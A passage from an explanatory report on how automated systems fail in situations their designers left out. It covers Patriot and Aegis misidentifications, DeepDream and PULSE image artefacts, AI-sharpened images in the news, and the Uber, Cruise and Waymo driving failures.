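The board also criticised how work was divided between the software and the crew. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but it was poorly suited to a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Tornado inquiry noted that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

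The board recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that better crews would have prevented much, because the identification failures left them little time and little information to overrule the software. This is a fair objection to control on its own, since an operator can correct a wrong classification only with information the software lacks, such as the jet's planned route or a report from a radar aircraft. The board also asked for better links between systems, and the extra control would have helped little without them.

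The Army Research Laboratory set out to study whether Patriot operators were alert enough, and reached a similar view. Its researchers warned against blaming the crews too much and pointed to faulty ideas from early in the design that were difficult and expensive to correct later.

Holding fire also carries risks. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The software had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Long operation was therefore an edge case for this hand-written software, even though soldiers in a war were obviously likely to need it.

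The board cautioned that each of the 2003 incidents involved a complex chain of failures, often with too little data to establish the exact causes. The broad missile criteria were not the only cause of the Tornado crew's deaths. A working reply from the aircraft, a call from headquarters or a more sceptical operator might each have saved them.

### Why most alarms can be false

The mix of aircraft and missiles in the sky made the problem worse. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

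Now suppose that a system flags every missile but also wrongly flags 1 friendly sortie in 1,000. This error rate is invented, to show how the arithmetic works. If $F$ is the number of friendly sorties, $f$ the share wrongly flagged, $M$ the number of missiles and $d$ the share of them detected, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are friendly} = \frac{F f}{F f + M d} = \frac{41{,}000 \times 0.001}{41{,}000 \times 0.001 + 9 \times 1} = \frac{41}{50}$$

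So 82% of the alarms are for friendly aircraft. The same system classifies 40,968 of 41,009 objects correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. Someone who has heard only the accuracy figure will naturally trust an alarm.

A lower error rate helps, but it has to be very low:

| Friendly sorties wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
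| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

False alarms equal true ones when the system wrongly flags about 1 sortie in 4,600. In the kind of war that calls for automatic firing, with 500 missiles and 500 friendly sorties, for example, the original error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce on average half a false alarm and 500 true ones. Trusting the same software would therefore be sensible in this war but reckless in the other.

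Patriot's actual record was better than the invented one. It fired on two friendly aircraft, or about 1 for every 20,500 sorties. It also fired on nine missiles, so two of its eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. Ding gives 25% of 12 engagements because he includes the F-16 that the Patriot radar locked on to, but only the F-16 fired in that incident.

These figures count only shots, and a crew may reject an alarm without firing. The board's public summary does not include the number of false alarms. Ding notes that pilots feared flying through airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often, which suggests that the shootdowns were a small part of a larger problem.

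Counting each sortie once also understates how many opportunities there were for error, because about 60 Patriot units were in the region and one flight could pass several of them. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million observations. That is an upper limit, but the board also put the possible number in the millions. At one fatal mistake per million observations, 2.46 million would lead to two or three shootdowns. A tester would need a vast number of trials to measure an error rate that low.

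This is a good reason not to rely on the classifier alone. The board recommended repairing Mode IV and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. If a working identification system cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged aircraft in the invented example, the 41 false alarms would fall to about four. The benefit would be much smaller if the identification system tended to fail on the same aircraft as the classifier.

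### The airliner and the USS *Vincennes*

Iran Air Flight 655 was the only airliner among these cases. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

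The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft, helped to classify them and matched them with weapons. The Navy had wanted Aegis for war on the open ocean, and here it met a civilian aircraft in a crowded strait. The official investigation nevertheless found that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but that the crew reported it was descending towards them, as an attacking jet might.

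Ding describes several possible reasons for the misreading. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on a scratch pad during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, says he fought for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and lost. The crew may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a shrinking altitude.

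A reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway gives a different explanation. Aegis gave each tracked aircraft a number. It may have automatically changed the airliner's number to one that another ship had assigned, then given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the *Vincennes* crew asked about the old number, they would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

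The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the crew was struggling to compare altitudes, a rate-of-change indicator would have helped. If the track numbers had changed, the same indicator would have shown the landing aircraft's descent and made the crew more confident in their mistaken belief. They would have needed an alert that the track number now belonged to a different aircraft.

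Either way, the design probably had faults. The evidence points to a display and a numbering procedure that were hard to use under pressure, and not to the fault in the popular example, software that had no way of representing an airliner. The system's open-ocean purpose may help explain why the designers paid too little attention to such problems, but we can't separate its effect from the accident alone, because a display that makes it hard to tell whether an aircraft is climbing would be a problem wherever the ship operated.

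The tests of Aegis better support the idea that its developers had left situations out. The General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress, reported on them three weeks after the accident. It had done its interviews before the accident, so hindsight could hardly have influenced them. Contractors tested a different version from the one the Navy used, on land and without firing real missiles. In tests at sea, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to start when aircraft left the test zone. They could also work out roughly what type of threat to expect. A system and crew could do well in such tests without ever having to decide whether an unexpected aircraft was a threat.

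Official investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on human error under stress. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in their report and none to RCA, the company that built the system. This shows that the investigators paid little attention to RCA, but it is not evidence that RCA was at fault. Jaffe is not a neutral witness, since he is describing an argument he lost. The strongest evidence for a design problem is that operators had to do arithmetic during combat to learn something the computer could have shown them.

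In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* misidentified an even more familiar aircraft, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18F that was preparing to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). A Navy fighter returning to its carrier is a routine encounter for a cruiser. A Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the error (Seck, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

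### Kuwait, March 2026

The latest case shows that people can blame an automated system before they know what happened. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, first said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

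Many people took "air defences" to mean missiles fired from the ground, and early rumours named Patriot. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report attributing the shootdown to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Journal reported that a single pilot fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026). CENTCOM would not say whether Kuwaiti planes were involved, because the investigation was still under way.

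Unverified video supports the account that a fighter pilot shot down the jets. According to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), the footage appears to show an F/A-18 close to an F-15E, and the damage is consistent with a small heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. He suggested that ground controllers might have wrongly directed the pilot to the jets and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but the former pilot found even this explanation hard to believe.

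If the pilot did identify the jets by eye, his mistake has a precedent. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. People can misidentify familiar aircraft too, so a misidentification alone is not evidence of a faulty classifier.

Kuwaiti forces also had a recent reason to fear missing a real threat. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port on 1 March, less than a day before the jets went down. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a US Army review that found radar had not detected the drone. The Journal's source said that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar picked up the American jets flying towards them. A force that has just failed to detect an attacker will probably be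 quicker to fire at the next unidentified aircraft, whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

Public information had not fully explained the misidentification by 24 September, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire but does not identify who fired. On the available evidence, a fighter pilot is more likely to have shot them down than a missile battery, and none of that evidence indicates that a learned system identified the jets as hostile.

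## Why do image programs add things that were not in the picture?

Some programs that alter photographs add things the camera never recorded. The best-known example is DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that was meant to exaggerate and filled pictures of clouds with dogs and birds. Programs that sharpen blurred photographs are supposed to be faithful, but they also have to invent detail. In 2026 these invented details embarrassed police forces in New Zealand and the United States and spread false impressions of two killings in Minneapolis.

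### How DeepDream works

According to Miller's *DeepDream*, the Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev wrote the program one night in May 2015 to explore how image classifiers work layer by layer. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes such a classifier as a stack of 10 to 30 layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into new numbers, called activations. Activations in the early layers tend to rise when the image contains edges or corners. Those in the middle layers respond to parts such as a door or a leaf, and those in the last few layers respond to whole buildings or trees.

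During training, the images stay the same and the procedure adjusts the network's parameters. DeepDream keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Pass an image through the trained network and stop at a chosen layer.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether a higher or lower value would strengthen that layer's response.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the directions that strengthen it.
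4. Pass the changed image through the network and repeat.

In symbols, each round makes this update:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the list of activations it produces at the chosen layer. The sum of the squared activations, $\lVert a(x)\rVert^2$, measures how strongly the layer responds. The gradient $\nabla_x$ has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast that sum would rise if the pixel's value increased. The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number that controls how much the image changes in each round. The factor ½ only simplifies the algebra.

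Writing out the gradient explains why faint resemblances grow:

$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a(x)\rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i(x)\,\nabla_x a_i(x)$$

Each activation pushes the pixels in the direction that would increase it, and the push is proportional to its current size. Suppose a patch of cloud produces an activation of 3 for bird-like shapes and 1 for tower-like shapes. If both are equally sensitive to the pixels, the push towards a bird is three times as strong. The patch then looks slightly more like a bird, so the bird activation rises and the next push is stronger. After enough rounds, there is a detailed bird in the cloud.

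To get better pictures, Google's code notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, shifts the image at random before each step, evens out the size of the steps, and works on the image at several scales.

Choosing a low layer mostly produces strokes and simple ornament, while choosing a high layer produces whole objects. The original photograph also affects what appears. Mordvintsev and his colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

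### Why there are so many dogs

The network behind the most famous pictures had learned from the ImageNet challenge set, a collection of photographs for an annual contest in image recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the set, which has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training photographs. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

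Dogs therefore made up 12% of the categories, and Hertzmann's *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* gives the same figure for the data set as a whole. Their share of the photographs must have been close to that, between 10.7% and 12.2%, because no category had more than 1,300 training photographs and the average was 1,281.

Dogs made up 12% of the training photographs. This prepared the network well for the contest, whose test set had 100 photographs in every category and so was also 12% dogs. Dogs were over-represented only once people used the network for DeepDream and gave it pictures of the sky.

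The best evidence that the dogs came from the training data is that networks trained on other photographs produced pictures without dogs. Mordvintsev and his co-authors also ran their program on a network that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had trained on photographs of places, and starting from random noise, it produced images of architecture. Hertzmann reproduces later pictures from networks trained on places and on cars, and these have no dogs in them either. These comparisons come close to changing only the training data, which outside auditors of face analysis software could not do. The test is informal, though, because people chose the few pictures to show, and nobody counted what appeared in a larger sample.

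The challenge set also has many categories of household objects, but Hertzmann notes that these appear much less often in DeepDream pictures, so the number of photographs doesn't explain everything. He suggests that household objects appear less because they have little in common visually. All birds have eyes and beaks, but a saxophone and an umbrella share few features.

The fine distinctions between breeds probably contributed too. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry to the 2012 contest, explains that breeds of husky can look very similar, while dogs of the same breed can look very different. A network that must separate 120 breeds needs many activations that respond to small differences between dogs, and DeepDream strengthens all of them. The digital art organisation Rhizome quotes a contest team that searched for dogs' heads, using the eyes and noses, because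 the bodies change shape too much. If trained networks also rely on heads, that would explain why DeepDream pictures are full of eyes.

### The dumbbells that came with arms

*Inceptionism* also describes a more direct way to find out what a network has learned. The engineers started with random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score of one category, such as "banana". They also required neighbouring pixels to be related as they are in real photographs, because the method worked badly otherwise. When they did this for "dumbbell", every picture included part of a muscular arm.

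They suggested that the network's training data might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it, such as one lying on the floor. *What the dog-fish and camel-bird can tell us* (Birkett, 2015) compares the result to believing that cherries only occur on top of ice cream sundaes. The network has learned that dumbbells and arms occur together, but nothing in its training separates the dumbbell from the arm.

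This explanation is plausible, but the engineers offered it as a guess and did not report checking the training photographs. A picture designed to get the highest possible score will include anything that raises the score, so arms could appear even if a fair number of the training photographs had shown dumbbells alone. The pictures also don't establish that the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell on a rack, because an arm can raise the score without being necessary for recognition. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms would have shown whether it could recognise them.

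DeepDream is good evidence that the make-up of the training data affects what a network responds to, but it's weak evidence about programs meant to restore photographs. In normal use, the same network labels a photograph without changing it. The animals appeared because engineers built a loop that alters the picture to strengthen any resemblance to what the network has learned. The dogs also came from too many examples of dogs in the training data, which is a different problem from having no examples of clouds.

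### Why sharpening a photograph means inventing detail

Restoring detail is difficult because many different sharp images shrink to the same blurred one. Suppose a program shrinks a grey photograph by replacing each block of four pixels with one pixel of their average value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. If the average is 100, 8,752,741 different blocks could have produced it. Most of them would look like random speckle, so a sharpening program can reject them. To choose among the rest, it has to rely on what it learned from its training data about how real photographs look.

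Older learned programs were trained to minimise the average error per pixel. If a dark strand of hair could be in either of two places, the safest answer is a grey smear across both. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best answer under squared error is exactly the weighted average of all the realistic images that fit the input, so the result is blurred.

PULSE, which they developed at Duke University, produces one sharp face instead of an average. It uses StyleGAN, a network from the chip company Nvidia that generates photographs of imaginary people. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers $z$ into a face $G(z)$. PULSE starts from a random $z$ and adjusts it over 100 steps, looking for a face that satisfies

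$$\lVert DS(G(z)) - I_{LR}\rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $I_{LR}$ is the blurred input, $DS$ is the operation that shrinks an image, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In plain terms, the program looks for an imaginary face that would look like the input if somebody shrank it. Like DeepDream, it follows a gradient through a network whose parameters stay fixed. It can turn an image of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones. Different starting points can produce visibly different people who all shrink to the same input.

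The faces looked convincing. Forty people rated images from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60, against 3.74 for the real high-resolution photographs and 2.92 for the best competing program. PULSE's faces even scored better than the real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness. But on a standard measure of how closely the pixels match the original, PULSE did worse than simple interpolation, which invents no detail. Menon and colleagues consider that measure irrelevant because they were not trying to recover the original. That is reasonable for their purposes, but anyone trying to identify a suspect needs the original face.

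### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020, shortly after an easy-to-use version of the code appeared online, somebody gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) describes the man as having blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Ness, who teaches machine learning, ran the code to check that the result was real. When he tried photographs of himself and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, PULSE also produced faces that looked white.

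Menon and colleagues thought the most likely cause was StyleGAN, which had learned from 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. They cite a study that found 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black. Leaving other groups aside, if a blurred image fits white and Black faces equally well, and a program chooses among the fitting faces in the proportions StyleGAN generates them, it will return a white face 88% of the time. The image would have to fit Black faces about seven times as well for the two outcomes to be equally likely.

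The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model as PULSE with a different search method and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. He therefore suspected that the problem was PULSE's way of choosing a face rather than the data.

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. They varied the region of $z$ values that PULSE searches and tried many more random starting points, but neither change seemed to make a difference. They also measured how often PULSE found any matching face. In a small sample, it found one for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people, and they did not think this gap was the main cause. This measure could not have detected the main problem, because a white face that shrinks to a Black person's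 blurred photograph counts as a match.

Later work further supports the data explanation. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) tested PULSE with a generator whose training images were 50% cats. With this balanced generator, PULSE appeared to meet the paper's fairness criteria, except when the input was a single pixel. So PULSE's search method does not always produce lopsided results. However, the test used animals, and results may differ for human faces. Klingemann's pictures also show that StyleGAN could produce better matches than the one PULSE returned, although a few examples can't show how often. Most likely, StyleGAN's imbalance caused most of the problem and the search did too little to counteract it.

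The 72.6% figure describes StyleGAN's output, so the makeup of its training data is somewhat uncertain. Generators of this type sometimes omit some of the variety in their training data, and Menon and colleagues note that this may have made an existing imbalance worse.

The team did not notice the problem before the release because they had tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers commonly used to compare such programs and that was almost 90% white. Alex Damian told The Register that they would have spotted the problem with a more varied test set. The team also published a model card, a short statement of a program's intended uses and limits. In it, they describe the face version of PULSE as purely an art project and warn people not to use it for identification.

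Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, found the lack of testing astounding. She told The Verge that people of colour are "not 'edge cases' authors can just forget". The term can also apply to common cases that developers left out, though, and using it does not excuse the omission. The Verge adds that a set of faces that matched the United Kingdom's demographics would still be mostly white.

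### Sharpened photographs in the news

On 16 September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. They described it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), a staff member had used AI to improve a blurred image, against the force's policy, and the program had added the wrong logo.

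Comparing the sharpened picture with the blurred one might not have exposed the mistake. *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on image restoration, calls such errors "extrinsic hallucinations". The restored image shows the scene incorrectly but is consistent with everything the original recorded. The manager of a music shop in Auckland could correct the police because he knew what the guitar was.

Viewers usually have no such check. In January 2026 immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Somebody used AI to sharpen a blurred frame from a video of the moments before the shooting, and the image spread widely. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that US Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a Senate speech. One agent in the picture had no head, and Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared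 online* found that a leg had blended into a gun on the ground. Social media users also claimed that an AI-altered image showed Pretti holding a gun, but he was holding a phone, according to Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*. A phone that looks like a gun is much harder to notice than a missing head.

Earlier that month a masked immigration officer had shot and killed Renee Good in the same city. People asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the officer's mask, and it generated a face. A blurred image limits which faces are possible, but the pixels of a mask contain no information about the features underneath, so almost any lower face would have fitted. Users named the man in the picture as Steve Grove. The AI Incident Database's *Grok Reportedly Generated False 'Unmasked' Images of ICE Agent* records allegations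 that this led to the harassment of at least two uninvolved men.

A South Korean case looks more like the Obama photograph. In the summer of 2026, an image of a masked murder suspect spread on Instagram after somebody used AI to make the upper part of his face clearer. Some people concluded from the image that he was a foreigner. But Yoon points out in *Doctored photo of murder suspect fuels xenophobic speculation* that it isn't known whether the person who altered the image meant to change the suspect's apparent ethnicity.

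It is hard to say how much gaps in training data contributed to any of these errors, because the news reports don't describe the programs' training data and the wording of a user's request can also affect the result. Better data might have made the Squier logo less likely, but it could not have recovered a logo that the blur had erased. *Hallucination Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure and reduce invented detail, but accepts that no program can restore everything that is missing. It also warns that reducing invented detail may make images less sharp, and people want sharp images from these programs.

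Some police forces are reconsidering their use of AI to sharpen pictures. In September 2026 the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, withdrew an AI-sharpened picture from a break-in investigation. Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that his office will now use only unaltered images to identify suspects. Police in League City, Texas, faced questions after they sharpened a blurred mugshot with AI. According to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*, they plan to review their use of AI and make sure staff take clear photographs.

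## What happens when a driverless car meets a situation its designers left out?

A driverless car has to identify the things around it, predict where they are going and choose how to drive, and a gap in any of these steps can cause an accident. In the best-documented fatal crash, an Uber test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but did not predict in time that she would cross its path. More recently, Waymo's driverless taxis have mishandled familiar situations, including stopped school buses, dead traffic lights and closed freeway lanes. Some of these failures continued after Waymo had installed a fix.

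### From sensing to braking

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how Uber's car turned sensor readings into driving:

1. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan the surroundings.
2. The software picks out objects and labels each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
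3. It predicts each object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that comes with the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally gets the goal of continuing along that lane.
4. If a predicted path crosses the car's own, the software changes the car's speed or steering.

A wrong label does most of its damage when the software predicts a path. If it labels a person crossing the road as a vehicle, it will expect movement along the road instead of across it. A label that keeps changing can be just as harmful. In its simplest form, a prediction from earlier positions is

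$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + \tau\,\frac{x(t) - x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

where $x(t)$ is the object's position now, $x(t-\Delta)$ is its position a moment ago, and $\tau$ is how far ahead the software is looking. The fraction is the object's velocity, and working it out takes at least two positions. Uber's real method was more complicated, but it had the same need. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. With only one position left and no velocity, it usually treated the object as standing still.

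### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted was driving itself along a street in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the street, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The table shows how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
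|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
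| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road, because that was the goal it assigned to that label. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, which would have worked only if she had been standing still. The car slowed slightly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

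Uber's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from how the woman pushing a bicycle was moving, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. The NTSB's explanation for this is not entirely consistent. In one passage it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, while in another it describes a system that could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk. If the label depended on location, training the classifier on more images of people pushing bicycles would not have helped.

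Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The trip also met all of Uber's limits on speed, roads and weather. These limits defined the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers but had not designed the software to account for them.

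In the Tempe crash, the car's software discarded an object's old positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it did not account for jaywalking. Both were design decisions that engineers could have questioned beforehand. People often cite the crash as a failure of learning from examples, and that may be part of it, but the NTSB did not report what the classifier had trained on.

### The delayed braking

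The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests put its full braking at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. From 43.2 mph, which is 63.4 feet per second, the stopping distance at that rate is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{63.4^2}{2 \times 29.6} \approx 68 \text{ feet}$$

Immediate full braking might therefore just have stopped the car, though real brakes take a moment to build up force.

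Uber did not let the software brake that hard. It had capped automatic braking at about 0.71 g and limited how quickly the force could build. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the software did not brake or alert the operator for one second, while it checked the hazard and gave her a chance to take over. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision.

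Uber said it wanted to avoid braking hard for hazards that weren't there. Such braking is dangerous on a public road because the car may be hit from behind. But the design left the most severe emergencies entirely to the operator.

Even without the delay, the car would have hit at about 35 mph by a rough calculation, because Uber's limits made the braking force build up so slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake to reduce an impact, and allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. Those changes alone would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph.

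### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

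Uber had made the operator's inattention more likely and more dangerous. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had already identified 18 operators who broke its rule against using phones.

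Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a closed track that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

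When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software could treat jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal and kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Volvo's system stayed on, and each car again had two operators. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision. The company saw no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is little evidence of how the changes would have worked at 45 mph.

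### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A car can also do harm by following a sensible plan in the wrong situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's recall report, filed the following month, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so tried to move out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a camera had captured the woman's legs but the software had not tracked her correctly.

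Better perception would probably have prevented the dragging. But the plan was also flawed, because it let the car move before the software had established where the person was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump between two cars, but staying still is much safer after the car hits a person or something the software can't identify. Staying still also doesn't require the software to classify correctly what the car hit. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after certain collisions. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, so the change was never properly tested.

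### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the taxi crossed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

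Waymo explained the failure more precisely in the document it filed for its December recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars did have instructions to stop for school buses and not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. These instructions worked together until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classed a waiting taxi as an obstruction to the bus and made the taxi drive on. The designers had not provided for a stopped bus that the taxi appeared to be blocking.

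Waymo began deploying the new prediction method widely in mid-September 2025 and recorded the first known failure on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. It linked 12 citations to the defect, all from before the update was complete, and reported no collisions.

The defect probably doesn't explain every violation. CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any violations that happened before the new software was on the road must have had another cause.

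Violations also continued after the update. On 1 December, a Waymo taxi in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief (quoted in Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to suspend its service while students were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

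Waymo's November software update did not stop one of its driverless taxis from passing a school bus on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove on. The update had corrected how the software ranked two of its instructions, but it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer.

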